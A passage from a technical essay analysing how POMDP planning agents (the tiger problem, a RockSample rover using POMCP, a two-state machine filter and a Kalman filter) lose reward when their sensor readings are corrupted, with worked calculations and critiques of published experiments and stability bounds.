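| Inverted | +6.41 | −21.78 | 0 | 28.19 |
| Oppo | +9.00 | −22.00 | −2.59 | 31.00 |

In the Prob row, correcting the naive agent's model would gain it only 0.08, which is surprising given its overconfidence. Its rule is wrong for these reports, but by luck it does almost as well as the right one. Waiting for a lead of two instead of acting on the first report raises its chance of finding the safe door from 60% to 69%. That adds 2.77 to its expected reward, but the extra listening subtracts 2.85.

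This depends on the payoffs. If the penalty is 100, the naive agent opens a door at a lead of three while the informed agent waits for a lead of four, and the loss from the wrong model rises to 1.7. The naive agent now listens too little instead of too much.

Under Oppo, the loss from missing information is negative, so the informed agent does better than it would with honest reports. Flipping reports at random can't help an informed agent, since it could randomly flip honest reports itself. Oppo can help because it uses the tiger's location to make every report false, so an agent that knows this can infer exactly where the tiger is. But an agent that is unsure whether its sensor is inverted can't simply reverse each report.

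*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) makes a similar distinction for forecasting. It divides a forecaster's loss into miscalibration, information lost when the data were compressed into a score, and uncertainty that the data could never have removed. Adjusting the forecasts afterwards corrects only the miscalibration. Similarly, the tiger agent recovers 4 points by learning that the reports are random, but it would need better reports to recover the other 11.41.

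*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) measures miscalibration as the payoff someone loses by trusting the forecasts in a particular decision. It also defines a worst-case measure, the largest such loss over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. The tiger agent under Prob shows why one might want both measures. Its confidence is 28 percentage points too high, which hardly matters in this decision but could cause a severe loss in another.

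The wrong model affects the agent's choice by distorting both its belief and the α-vectors of any plan that involves listening. Listening once and trusting the report is worth 30q − 21, which is +4.5 with honest reports but −3 under Prob. An agent with the wrong model could therefore choose badly even if its belief were right, because it would overrate listening. Demirci and colleagues account for both effects in their bounds for controllers that plan and update with the wrong model, using an inequality that separates model error from belief error.

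### How much corruption a policy can absorb

Zhang and Zhu's kernels are all drastic, whereas Kraske and colleagues ask how small a change in the observation probabilities can do serious harm. They hold a policy fixed, let every observation probability move by up to δ in the most harmful direction, and search for the largest δ at which the policy still keeps a given share of its value. The search is efficient because allowing a larger δ can never improve the worst case.

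In the standard tiger problem, a δ of 0.0149 reduces the policy's value by 25%, and a δ of 0.0469 reduces it by 85%. The policy therefore loses most of its value if listening is 80% accurate instead of 85%.

A rough calculation without discounting shows why. With a penalty of 100, an agent that waits for a lead of two wins an average of 9.7 points per game from safe doors. It loses an average of 3.0 points to the tiger, which it meets in 3% of games, and 2.7 to listening, which leaves about 4. If accuracy falls to 0.835, it meets the tiger in 3.8% of games, and the extra encounters alone reduce those 4 points by 0.8.

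Agents in other problems can tolerate far more corruption. In the crying-baby problem, the agent loses a quarter of the value when δ reaches 0.14. In a version of RockSample, where a rover checks rocks before deciding which to collect, the same loss requires a δ of 0.71, and even the worst possible corruption reduces the value by only 35%.

The effect of measurement errors depends on the policy as well as the problem. Kraske and colleagues compare two policies for inspecting manufactured parts, one designed for a machine that is 99% accurate and the other for a machine that is about 90% accurate. Each accepts roughly one faulty part in a hundred when used with its intended machine, but the policy designed for the less accurate machine can tolerate more measurement error before it accepts too many faulty parts.

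### Zhang and Zhu's experiment

Zhang and Zhu tested their three kernels on a tiger agent that learns its α-vectors with a single-layer neural network. For each condition, they trained the agent for 4,500 games and ran a validation game after every tenth. They report results from 1,000 validation games from two training runs, using a discount of 0.95.

| | Honest | Prob | Rand | Oppo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
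| Safe door | 895 | 623 | 488 | 0 |
| Tiger's door | 105 | 376 | 479 | 999 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 33 | 1 |
| Average listens | 1.33 | 1.42 | 5.20 | 1.28 |
| Average discounted return | 4.42 | −2.91 | −7.61 | −19.50 |

The returns rank in the same order as in the exact calculation, but the discounted return for Oppo doesn't show how long the agent listened. At a discount of 0.95, listening forever loses 20 points, the same as opening the tiger's door. An agent that is bound to open that door therefore gets −20 whether it listens once or fifty times first, because each delay reduces the discounted penalty by exactly the points lost by listening.

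Except under Rand, the agent usually seems to open a door after a single report. An agent that always did so would choose the safe door in about 850 of 1,000 games with honest reports and 600 under Prob, slightly fewer than the table shows. Waiting until one door led by two reports would raise these numbers to 970 and 692, but would take at least two listens per game. This kind of training may well start with an agent that opens after one report. In Emami and colleagues' method, the agent starts with the α-vectors of a one-step planner, which opens a door at any belief above 0.633. Their trained agent did about as well as its starting point, opening 146 wrong doors in 1,000 games compared with 149.

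The number that stands out is the 5.20 listens under Rand. Zhang and Zhu attribute it to their "trap", in which contradictory reports keep the agent near even odds. Random reports do delay a lead of two, but not by enough to explain the result:

- An agent waiting for a lead of two listens 4.0 times on average under Rand and 3.8 times under Prob. If contradictory reports were the cause, Prob should have trapped the agent almost as badly, but there it listened only 1.42 times.
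- An agent that opens after one report can't get trapped, because any report takes it from even odds to 0.85. If the agent opened at a lead of one in four-fifths of games and at a lead of two in the rest, it would average 1.3 listens with honest reports, as observed, but only 1.6 with random ones.
- In 33 of the games under Rand, the agent opened neither door. Zhang and Zhu write that an agent still undecided after 50 steps is forced out. For an agent waiting for a lead of two, the chance of this is about one in 33 million per game.

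If those 33 games all ran to 50 steps, they would account for about 1,650 of the roughly 5,200 listens. The remaining games would still average 3.7 listens each, well above the average in any other condition.

More likely, the agent was following a different policy. Zhang and Zhu trained a new set of α-vectors under each kernel, and their plots show four different sets. When reports are random, opening a door earns −5 on average, no matter how confident the agent is. Training on such games could lower the value the agent assigns to opening a door, so that it needs more confidence before opening one. The validation games also took place during training, so the averages may mix policies from different stages, including some that rarely open a door.

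If so, the agent under Rand updated its belief as though 85% of reports were correct but had adjusted its actions to games where that wasn't true, so it was neither naive nor informed. It adjusted badly, because an agent that has learned that reports are worthless should open a door immediately. Emami and colleagues warn of this kind of failure. Their training method rewards value estimates that are consistent from one step to the next, and the agent can settle on estimates that are consistent but biased.

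The results under Oppo fit this explanation less well. An agent that adapted to its rewards should have learned to open the door that the reports point to, or at least to distrust the door it favoured. Instead, the agent chose the tiger's door in 999 games out of 1,000 after hardly any listening. Perhaps it tried the other door too rarely to learn from it, or perhaps the training responds more to the pattern of beliefs than to the rewards. One could settle the matter by training the α-vectors on honest reports, freezing them, and then switching on the Rand kernel. If the agent still listened about five times per game, contradictory reports would be the cause. A frozen agent that opens at a lead of one or two reports should average between one and four listens per game.

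## A rover that plans by simulation with false sensor readings

Zhang and Zhu also tested their kernels on RockSample. Unlike the tiger agent, which tracks two states and must open a door to finish the game, the RockSample rover tracks thousands of states and can always drive away. Before every move, it simulates possible futures from its current belief instead of looking up an action in precomputed α-vectors, so a false belief affects all of its simulations.

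### RockSample

Smith and Simmons introduced RockSample in 2004, and the survey *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2008) uses it to compare planners. A rover explores a square grid with rocks at known positions. Each rock is good (worth studying) or bad, with equal probability at the start. The rover always knows where it is. It can move, check any rock from a distance, or sample the rock it is standing on. In the standard scoring, sampling a good rock earns 10 points, sampling a bad one loses 10, and leaving by the eastern edge earns 10 and ends the game. Checking a rock takes time but loses no points.

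In Zhang and Zhu's version, a check from distance d is correct with probability

½ (1 + 2^(−d/20))

The chance that a sensor reading is correct is 75% from 20 squares away, 92% from five, 98% from one and 100% when the rover is standing on the rock.

### Planning from sampled states

A seven-by-seven grid with eight rocks has 49 × 2⁸ = 12,544 states, and larger versions have millions. Silver and Veness designed a planner for problems of this size, Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning (POMCP), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010). POMCP stores its belief as a collection of sampled states, called particles. If 80 of 1,000 particles have a certain rock as good, the rover's probability that the rock is good is 0.08. A turn goes as follows:

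1. The planner picks a particle at random and treats it as the true state.
2. It simulates a game from there, using a simulator that returns a next state, an observation and a reward for each action. It favours actions with a high average return so far, plus a bonus for those it has rarely tried: V + c√(log N / n), where V is the average return, N counts visits to this point in the game, n counts tries of the action, and c sets the size of the bonus.
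3. Once the simulation goes beyond the futures already explored, the planner finishes it with a simple rule such as random moves, then updates the averages along the path.
4. After many simulations, the rover takes the action with the highest average return and receives a real observation.
5. The planner updates the belief by simulating that action from randomly chosen particles. It keeps a resulting state only if the simulated observation matches the real one, and repeats this until the collection is full again.

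The last step applies Bayes' rule by trial and error. It tends to keep states that often produce the observation and discards most of the others.

### How a false reading removes the truth

Suppose the rover has 1,000 particles, half of which represent a certain rock as good. The rock is good, but a check from five squares away gives a false "bad" reading. A good-rock particle produces that reading in only 8% of simulations, and a bad-rock particle in 92%. When the collection is full again, about 80 particles represent the rock as good. A second false reading leaves about seven, and a third leaves less than one on average, with none left in about half of cases.

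An exact Bayesian agent would still give the truth a probability of 0.0006, and three correct readings would bring its belief back to even odds. The rover can't recover this way once the last good-rock particle is gone. If it gets a correct "good" reading from five squares away, 8% of simulations from the bad-rock particles produce the same reading through simulated sensor error. The planner keeps these simulations and refills the collection with bad-rock particles.

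A false reading taken on top of the rock does even more damage. The model treats the sensor as perfect there, so one false "bad" removes every good-rock particle, and even exact Bayesian updating would set the probability that the rock is good to zero. If the next check from the same spot correctly gives "good", no particle can produce that reading, so the planner could simulate forever without finding a match.

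The usual remedy is to add new particles by altering existing ones, which Silver and Veness call reinvigoration. In their version of Battleship, for example, they swap the positions of two ships. The rover's planner could flip the state of a rock in some of the particles. This can restore the true state after it has been lost, but the alterations have to be designed for each problem. In their Pac-Man problem, Silver and Veness accept a new particle only if it is consistent with the last observation, which would exclude the true state if that observation was false.

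*Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (2023) points to another cause of particle loss. POMCP reuses particles from its search, so the rover has few particles left after a reading that its simulations rarely produced. The paper's planner avoids this by keeping its belief separate from the search. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026) uses POMCP as a baseline and gives it the true belief whenever an unseen observation makes POMCP's own belief collapse. This makes the comparison between planners fairer, but a rover in the field has no access to the true belief.

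### The results

Zhang and Zhu ran 500 games in each condition. Each game had eight rocks, whose states they drew at random. Prob let through 80% of the correct readings, Rand replaced readings with random ones, and Oppo made every reading false.

| | Honest | Prob | Rand | Oppo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discounted return | 15.26 | 13.78 | 8.93 | 5.68 |
| Undiscounted return | 23.42 | 21.34 | 15.68 | 10.04 |
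| Rocks sampled | 1.34 | 1.15 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Checks | 4.37 | 4.50 | 5.74 | 5.57 |
| Total steps | 14.21 | 13.88 | 14.65 | 12.86 |

As the readings get worse, the rover samples fewer rocks. Under Oppo it samples none, and its undiscounted return is almost exactly the 10 points it gets for leaving. It makes 7.3 moves per game under Oppo, compared with 8.5 with honest readings (total steps minus checks and samples). Zhang and Zhu's maps of where the rover went also show it taking close to the fastest route out under Oppo.

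The rover was cautious even when its sensor readings were honest. It sampled an average of only 1.34 rocks per game, although about four of the eight rocks are good in an average game. Silver and Veness's rover averaged a discounted return of 20.71 with eight rocks on a seven-by-seven grid, though they gave it hints about which actions to prefer.

### Tracing mistakes to false readings

Zhang and Zhu also tried to find out which false readings led to mistakes. They were interested in cases where a false reading changed a correct belief about a rock, and the rover later reached that rock and either sampled it when it was bad or passed it up when it was good. They sorted every reading by its content and by what the rover did afterwards. These are the counts for deceived readings, meaning those the kernel had altered.

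| Deceived reading and what followed | Prob | Rand | Oppo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Good", rover sampled the rock | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| "Good", rover visited but didn't sample | 2 | 5 | 29 |
| "Good", rover never visited | 90 | 696 | 1,621 |
| "Bad", rover didn't sample | 85 | 513 | 1,134 |
| "Bad", rover sampled anyway | 81 | 158 | 0 |
| Share counted as causing a mistake | 51% | 76% | 98% |

The percentages count the first and fourth rows as mistakes and leave out the third, which makes deception look more effective than it was. The third row contains false "good" readings after which the rover never visited the rock. There is no equivalent row for false "bad" readings. Since the five rows add up to all the deceived readings, false "bad" readings about rocks the rover never went near seem to be in the fourth row, where they count as mistakes. Mistakes make up 33%, 38% and 41% of all deceived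 readings.

It's also doubtful that the false readings caused all of these mistakes. The honest rover also passed up most good rocks, and it never visited the rock after 426 of its 1,007 "good" readings. Several readings about the same rock can each count as a mistake even if the rover made only one decision. Zhang and Zhu recorded 639 changes of belief under Oppo but attributed 1,134 mistakes to false readings. A better test would replay each game with a single reading corrected to see whether the rover acts differently.

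### Why the rover headed for the exit

The first row of that table is the strangest, because the rover went on to sample the rock after only eight of the 2,451 false "good" readings across the three conditions. A naive rover should have made this mistake far more often. From one square away, a single false "good" raises its belief that the rock is good from 50% to 98%, and under Oppo every further check would confirm the error.

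The returns under Rand are just as hard to explain. Random readings contain no information about the rocks, so about half of the rocks sampled should be bad, and the gains and losses should cancel. The rover would then average about 10 points, all from the exit, but it averaged 15.68. It sampled 0.57 rocks per game, so the extra 5.68 points amount to about 10 points per rock, and nearly every rock it sampled must have been good.

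The likely explanation is an unusual scoring rule. Zhang and Zhu reward a sample only if the rock is good and the rover believes it is good, and penalise it otherwise. They write that this lowers the returns in the rover's simulations when its particles are wrong. But an ordinary POMCP simulation contains only the particle's version of the rock. To find a mismatch, the simulator must look up the real rock, which gives the planner information the rover isn't supposed to have.

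With such a simulator, sampling a bad rock always looks like a loss, however many false "good" readings the rover has received. Sampling a good rock looks worthwhile only if the rock is good in enough particles. False readings can therefore make the rover skip good rocks but can't make it sample bad ones. Under Oppo, good rocks look bad to the rover and sampling bad rocks incurs a penalty in simulation, so the only reward left is for exiting.

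Another experiment by Zhang and Zhu also suggests that the simulator had information about the deception. When they gave the rover a one-point reward for each deceptive reading, its average number of checks under Rand rose from 5.47 to 36.14. POMCP chooses actions by their simulated returns, so the simulations must have included these rewards.

The experiment therefore probably understates the harm. If a rover with an ordinary simulator sampled 1.34 rocks per game under Oppo, as the honest rover did, and all of them were bad, its undiscounted return with the standard penalty would be about −3.4 instead of 10.04.

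The exit still limits the rover's losses, because the rover gets 10 points for taking it whatever it believes about the rocks. The tiger agent has no such option, and its discounted return under Oppo was −19.50. But a safe fallback limits the loss only if the agent chooses it, so it doesn't help when false readings make the risky option look good.

This also affects how to read Kraske and colleagues' finding that even the worst corruption reduces a RockSample policy's value by only 35%. Their analysis excludes observations that are impossible under the original model. If their rover's sensor is also perfect at zero distance, readings taken on top of a rock can't be false. The policy also depended on very few readings. In a related test on a five-by-five grid, the solver found that only two of 3,840 adjustable observation parameters mattered.

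### Why more simulations don't help

Zhang and Zhu repeated the experiment with more simulations and more particles, and found "very limited influence" on the rover's returns and decisions. One should expect this from Silver and Veness's convergence proof. They prove that the estimated values approach the optimal ones as the number of simulations, N, increases, with a bias that shrinks in proportion to log N / N, but only if the simulations start from the true belief.

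After one false "bad" reading from five squares away, the rover gives the good rock a 0.08 probability of being good. Under standard scoring, it values sampling the rock at 0.08 × 10 − 0.92 × 10, or −8.4. A short search might estimate this as −7 or −10, and a long one will get very close to −8.4. Sampling the rock would earn +10, but no amount of searching will reveal this, because the simulations only work out the consequences of what the rover already believes.

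With 100,000 particles instead of 1,000, about 65 good-rock particles would survive three false readings, so later correct readings could still bring the belief back to the truth. But adding particles only brings the belief closer to the one that exact Bayesian updating would give with the same wrong model, and that belief is also wrong if the false readings continue.

### Guarantees for planning with a simplified model

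Some recent work deliberately plans with an inaccurate observation model. A robot with a camera might need a large neural network to predict what it will see, which is too slow to run in thousands of simulations. Lev-Yehudi, Barenboim and Indelman, in *Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2024), work out how much a cheaper model can distort the planned value. For each state x, let Δ(x) be the sum, over all observations, of the absolute difference between the probabilities that the two models give. This is twice the total variation distance. For any fixed policy,

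|V(accurate) − V(simplified)| ≤ Σᵢ Vᵢᵐᵃˣ × E[Δ(xᵢ)]

The sum runs over future steps, Vᵢᵐᵃˣ is the largest return still possible from step i, and the expectation is over the states that the policy is likely to reach. A model that is wrong only in places the robot won't visit therefore does little harm. The robot can compute Δ in advance at a sample of states, so it doesn't need the computationally demanding model while planning.

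Suppose the rover will make five checks and can never gain or lose more than 20 further points. If the sensor is 92% accurate in the rover's model but 91% accurate in reality, Δ is 0.02 for each check and the planned value is off by at most 2 points. If the readings are actually random, Δ is 0.84 and the limit on the error is 84 points, which is too high to be useful.

Lev-Yehudi and colleagues assume that the robot still updates its real belief with the accurate model. Their bound also applies to a naive rover before its first reading, because its initial belief is correct and its policy is a rule that assigns actions to histories. Once the rover has updated its belief on a false reading, it next plans from a wrong belief, and the bound doesn't cover that error.

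*Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Barenboim and Indelman, 2023; extended in 2025) limits, with certainty, the error of a planner that considers only some of the possible states and observations. At each future step, the error in a policy's value grows by at most the largest possible reward times the probability of the futures left out. The planner can compute this limit as it runs and use it to rule out actions, including in a variant of POMCP. But it calculates those probabilities from its own model, so with a faulty sensor the guarantee would apply to the modeled problem rather than the real one.

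*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) extends this kind of result to agents that give bad outcomes more weight than average ones. It measures risk as the average cost in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 10%. The planner uses a simplified model to compute upper and lower bounds on this cost, and discards an action if its lower bound is higher than another action's upper bound. The bounds it estimates from simulations hold with high probability rather than certainty.

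Kraske and colleagues' guarantee covers an agent that misreads its sensors from the start, but it requires the policy to be a finite controller, with a fixed action for each memory state. POMCP never produces such a controller because it replans after every reading.

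## False readings about a state that keeps changing

The tiger stays behind its door and a good rock stays good, so an old reading is as useful to the agent as a new one. When the state can change, readings go out of date, and an agent that models the change gives them less and less weight as they age, whether they were true or false.

### A machine with a stuck sensor

Suppose a machine runs either hot or cold and switches with probability 0.1 at each step. After each step, the agent reads a sensor that it believes is 85% accurate. The machine is cold, but the sensor is stuck on "hot".

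Let x be the agent's probability that the machine is hot. The prediction step changes it to

p = 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x

and another "hot" reading changes it to

x′ = 0.85p / [0.85p + 0.15(1 − p)]

The first five false readings raise the belief from even odds to 0.850, 0.953, 0.973, 0.976 and 0.977, and it levels off there because each prediction then lowers the belief by as much as the next reading raises it. Setting x′ equal to x gives 0.56x² − 0.46x − 0.085 = 0, whose positive solution is 0.977.

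The agent's confidence is limited because the machine may have switched since the last step, with a 10% chance. Even if the agent was certain a moment ago, its prediction can't exceed 0.9, and one reading can raise that only to 0.981. The tiger agent has no such limit, and its log-odds keep growing for as long as the false reports continue.

The ceiling depends only on the readings and the agent's model, so it holds whatever the machine does. If the sensor stays stuck for a very long time, the machine will be hot for about half of that time, so the agent will be right about half the time while being 97.7% sure throughout.

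Suppose the fault ends while the machine is still cold. The agent gives cold a probability of 0.023, and the prediction step alone raises this to 0.119. One correct reading raises it to 0.43 and a second to 0.82. The agent's belief in the wrong state had already reached its maximum after five false readings, so recovery takes the same two correct readings whether the fault lasted five steps or five thousand. If the state were fixed, an agent that started at even odds and received twenty false readings would need twenty correct ones to return to even odds.

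A working sensor still errs 15% of the time, so the next two readings are both correct in only 72% of cases, and recovery can take longer. If the machine turns hot as the fault ends, the agent does not need to recover.

### What forgetting costs

An agent that assumes the state can change forgets true readings as well as false ones. After a long run of correct readings, one false reading lowers the machine agent's belief in the truth from 0.977 to 0.57, and a second lowers it to 0.18. The table shows how these beliefs change with the switching probability the agent assumes.

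| Assumed chance of switching | Ceiling on belief | Correct readings needed to favour the truth after a long fault | Belief in the truth after a long correct run and one false reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.977 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 3 | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.9998 | 4 | 0.993 |
| 0 | None below 1 | One more than the number of false readings | Almost 1 |

An agent recovers from false readings much faster if it assumes even a very small chance that the state will switch. If it assumes a chance of one in a thousand, it needs only four correct readings to recover from a fault of any length. It needs more readings the less change it assumes, so a filter that tracks a slowly drifting position can take a long time to recover from a false fix.

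If the machine really switches a tenth of the time, the doubt left by a ceiling of 0.977 is justified. The ceiling becomes a problem when the agent overestimates how often the machine switches. Suppose an action gains 1 point if the machine is hot and loses 50 if it is cold, so it is worth taking only if the probability of hot is above 0.980. An agent that assumes a 0.1 chance of switching will never take it, even if the machine has been hot all year and every reading has been correct. An agent that assumes 0.01 and starts at even odds will take it after three "hot" readings.

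### Filter stability

Once the sensor works again, the agent's model is correct and only its current belief is wrong. Mathematicians study this situation as filter stability, where the "filter" is the repeated belief update. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2024) reviews the results for POMDPs. The filter is stable if two agents' beliefs converge when they start with different beliefs but use the same correct model and receive the same readings. The wrong starting belief must give some probability to every state that is actually possible, because no reading can raise a probability of zero.

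*Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient* (McDonald and Yüksel, 2019) describes two ways an agent can recover from a wrong belief. The state may change so much that where it started no longer matters, or the readings may be informative enough to reveal the state whatever the agent believed at first. The first works even while the sensor gives false readings, because the prediction step doesn't use readings. The tiger never moves, so only the second can correct the tiger agent, and it requires honest reports.

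The Dobrushin coefficient measures how quickly a changing state stops depending on its past. For each pair of states, we take the smaller of the two probabilities of each possible next outcome and add these up. The coefficient is the lowest total over all pairs. It is 1 if every state leads to the same distribution, and 0 if some pair has no outcome in common.

A hot or cold machine stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. For each possible next state, the smaller of the two probabilities of reaching it is 0.1, and these sum to a transition coefficient, k_P, of 0.2. The prediction step multiplies the total variation distance between two beliefs by at most 1 − k_P, which here is 0.8. For the tiger, k_P is 0, so prediction does not bring the beliefs closer together. When a parent feeds the crying baby, k_P is 1, because the baby ends up sated either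 way and any earlier disagreement disappears. If the agent has several actions, the guarantee has to use the lowest coefficient among them.

The observation coefficient, k_O, is calculated the same way, by comparing the readings that each state produces. For a sensor with 85% accuracy, k_O is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3.

The reweighting step makes stability hard to prove, because it can push two beliefs further apart, as it did with the two parents who heard the same cry, and it can do so even on average. In a three-state example from McDonald and Yüksel, the beliefs are 0.15 apart before a reading, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.186 apart on average afterwards. McDonald and Yüksel prove that a reading multiplies the expected distance by at most 2 − k_O. A full step therefore multiplies it by at most

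(1 − k_P)(2 − k_O)

and if this is below 1, the two beliefs converge exponentially fast. For the machine it is 0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36, so the result guarantees nothing.

Yet the machine agent does forget, because of its prediction step. As with the tiger, the same reading leaves the gap between two agents' log-odds unchanged. The prediction step then shrinks that gap by at least a fifth, whether the readings are true or false. For example, when the fault ends, the misled agent's log-odds differ by 7.48 from those of an agent that is 97.7% sure of the truth. After two correct readings, the difference can be at most 0.8 × 0.8 × 7.48 = 4.79, and it is actually 2.22.

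With two states, the gap in log-odds is the same as the Hilbert metric, a distance that many older stability proofs use. *Exponential contractions and robustness for approximate Wonham filters* (2023) traces the metric's usefulness to Birkhoff's theorem that positive linear operators bring points closer together under it. McDonald and Yüksel object that the older proofs need strong assumptions about how the state mixes. With finitely many states, the proofs require that if one state can lead to a given next state in one step, every state can. The ignored baby breaks this condition, because a sated baby may stay sated but a hungry one can't become sated. The example's Dobrushin coefficient is 0.1, which is positive but too low to satisfy McDonald and Yüksel's own condition.

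Oddly, their condition is also easier to meet with a worse sensor, as they acknowledge. The machine would satisfy it only if the sensor's accuracy were below 62.5%. The proof adds two effects of a reading even though they may cancel each other out. With a perfect sensor, both agents learn the state immediately and the gap falls to zero, but the bound allows the gap to double.

### New error at every step

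While the sensor is stuck, every reading adds new error to the agent's belief, so results about a wrong starting belief don't cover this case. Chigansky and van Handel (2007) connect the two problems in *Model robustness of finite state nonlinear filtering over the infinite time horizon*. Updating with a slightly wrong model amounts to updating with the right one and then making a small error after each step. If the filter forgets each error exponentially fast, the errors can't keep accumulating.

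Chigansky and van Handel prove a version of this in continuous time, for finitely many states, where any state can change directly into any other. Their bound on the long-run error has one term for the mistake in the transition rates and one for the mistake in the observation function, and it does not depend on the starting belief. They cite several earlier papers that used the same idea in discrete time. *Asymptotic Stability of the optimal filter for non-ergodic signals* also splits the total error into the errors made at each step, and adds them up using Birkhoff's contraction coefficient.

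In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci give an explicit bound for POMDPs. One agent updates with the true model and another with a learned model that is slightly wrong. They start with the same belief and see the same readings, which the true model generates. After t steps, the expected total variation distance between their beliefs is at most

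c(1 − aᵗ) / (1 − a), where a = (1 − k_P)(4 − 3k_O) and a must be below 1

- k_P and k_O are the Dobrushin coefficients of the transition and observation models, taking the worst case over the models that the agent might have learned.
- a limits how much of the existing error carries over from one step to the next.
- c limits the new error at each step. It equals B[δ_O + (3 − 2k_O)δ_P/2], where δ_O and δ_P are the errors in the parameters of the observation and transition models, and B limits how strongly the parameters affect the probabilities.

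The proof changes the model one part at a time, which splits the error after a step into three parts: one from the wrong observation model, one from the wrong transition model, and one from the error before the step. McDonald and Yüksel showed that a correct update multiplies that earlier error by at most (1 − k_P)(2 − k_O).

The first two pieces need a correction. It is easiest to average them over the readings one would expect if the wrong belief were right, but the actual readings follow the true belief. Each correction adds up to (1 − k_P)(1 − k_O) times the old error. The old error's total multiplier is therefore

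(1 − k_P)[(2 − k_O) + 2(1 − k_O)] = (1 − k_P)(4 − 3k_O) = a

So the error after each step is at most a times the previous error, plus c. It starts at zero, so after t steps it is at most c(1 + a + a² + … + aᵗ⁻¹), which is the formula in the theorem. It never exceeds c/(1 − a). In Zolnouri and Cayci's four-state example, a is 0.88, and the long-run error is at most about 8.4 times the error from a single step.

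The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and observations, and that the probabilities have a "log-linear" form, which keeps them all above zero. The true model must have the same form, with parameters close to the learned ones. The theorem also assumes a fixed sequence of actions, so it doesn't account for a wrong belief changing the agent's actions and therefore its readings. It doesn't cover a sensor that is always wrong, because the probability of a correct reading would be zero.

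Zolnouri and Cayci also ran simulations with 20 states and 20 possible observations. The error in the belief rose from zero and levelled off within 25 steps, and it grew roughly in proportion to the error in the model. But they kept only models with *a* in chosen stable ranges, so the simulations don't test what happens when *a* is above 1.

For the machine, a is 0.8 × 3.1 = 2.48, which is above 1, so the theorem gives no bound. If the sensor is 84% accurate instead of 85%, c is 0.02, and the formula would allow an error greater than 1, the largest possible distance, by the fifth step. To bring a below 1, the machine would have to switch with a probability of at least 0.34 per step, or the sensor would have to be less than 54.2% accurate. Zolnouri and Cayci point out that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the machine is an example, since its filter forgets even though the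 condition is not met.

The log-odds argument does give a bound here. A reading from an 84% accurate sensor should move the log-odds by 1.66, but the agent moves them by 1.73, so each reading adds an error of at most 0.076. Each prediction removes at least a fifth of the existing error. The total error in log-odds therefore never exceeds 0.076/0.2 = 0.38, or at most 0.095 in probability.

This argument is also little use when the corruption is severe. If the sensor is inverted, so that only 15% of readings are correct, each step can add as much as 3.47 to the difference in log-odds between the naive agent and an informed one, and the limit is 17.3. The ceiling on belief already gives a tighter limit of 7.48, because neither agent's belief can go above 0.977 or below 0.023.

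### From belief error to lost reward

The α-vectors from the tiger problem give a simple way to turn an error in belief into a loss of reward. Suppose the agent values its plans with the correct α-vectors but applies them to a wrong belief. A plan's value is an average over states, so a belief that is off by e in total variation distance misvalues each plan by at most We, where W is the difference between the best and worst possible totals. The agent might overrate one plan by this much and underrate another, so a single decision costs at most 2We. If the expected error never exceeds e, the discounted loss over all decisions is at most

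2We / (1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.9, W is 10 and the bound is 200e. The agent can't lose more than 10 in total, so the bound is informative only if e is below 0.05. The limit of 0.095 for the slightly inaccurate sensor is above that threshold. A stuck sensor can put the agent's belief 0.95 away from that of an agent that has the truth, which makes the bound 190.

Demirci and colleagues analyze more carefully a controller that both plans and updates with an approximate model. When the belief is wrong only because it started wrong, they use filter stability to limit how much the error worsens the controller's decisions, since the error is smaller by the time later decisions are made. They measure the error with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability is misplaced and how far apart the confused states are. Mistaking a position for the one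 next to it therefore counts for less than mistaking it for one across the room.

*Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (Russo, Metelli and Restelli, 2025) studies an agent that knows how likely each sensor reading is in each state but must learn how the state changes. Its beliefs become more accurate as its transition model improves. Over T steps, the total reward it loses compared with the optimal policy grows at most in proportion to √(T log T), so running for a million steps instead of ten thousand raises this bound only about twelvefold.

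An earlier paper, *Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Known Observation Model in Average-Reward Setting* (Russo, Metelli and Restelli, 2024), reached a similar rate but compared the agent only with policies that try every action at least occasionally. To bound the belief error, both proofs need every transition to have a positive probability. They also assume that the observation model is correct, which rules out a faulty sensor.

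Belief errors can also distort what an agent learns about its goals. Zolnouri and Cayci's main application is learning a reward function from people's choices between pairs of recorded behaviours, when the learner has to infer the hidden states. Collecting more comparisons reduces the statistical error in the learned reward, but in their bound it doesn't reduce the error caused by wrong beliefs, which shrinks only with the square root of the belief error.

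These guarantees are useful when the model's errors are small, but none gives a useful limit on the loss when a sensor is badly wrong or controlled by an adversary. In those cases it is better to calculate the loss directly. Suppose the agent must choose a setting for the machine at each step and loses a point whenever the setting doesn't match the temperature. It starts at even odds and receives twenty false readings followed by only correct ones, while the machine stays cold. It loses 21 points, one for each false reading and one more before its belief recovers. An agent that treats the temperature as fixed loses at least 39, because it needs twenty correct readings to return to even odds. If the readings never stop being false, forgetting old readings helps very little. The first agent then chooses the wrong setting in more than nine steps out of ten, and is right only when the machine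 switches to the condition the agent already believed it was in.

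## False position fixes in a Kalman filter

A ship can be anywhere on a chart, so an agent that tracks it needs a belief over a continuous range of positions, unlike the machine with the stuck sensor, which was either hot or cold. The Kalman filter is the belief update for linear motion and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, and it represents the belief as a Gaussian too. Navigation systems use the filter to combine satellite position fixes with a prediction of the vehicle's position.

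A Gaussian belief has a mean, which is the agent's best estimate, and a variance, which describes its uncertainty. In a Kalman filter, the error in a false fix shifts the mean but does not affect the variance, so the agent is just as confident after a false fix as after a correct one.

### The update

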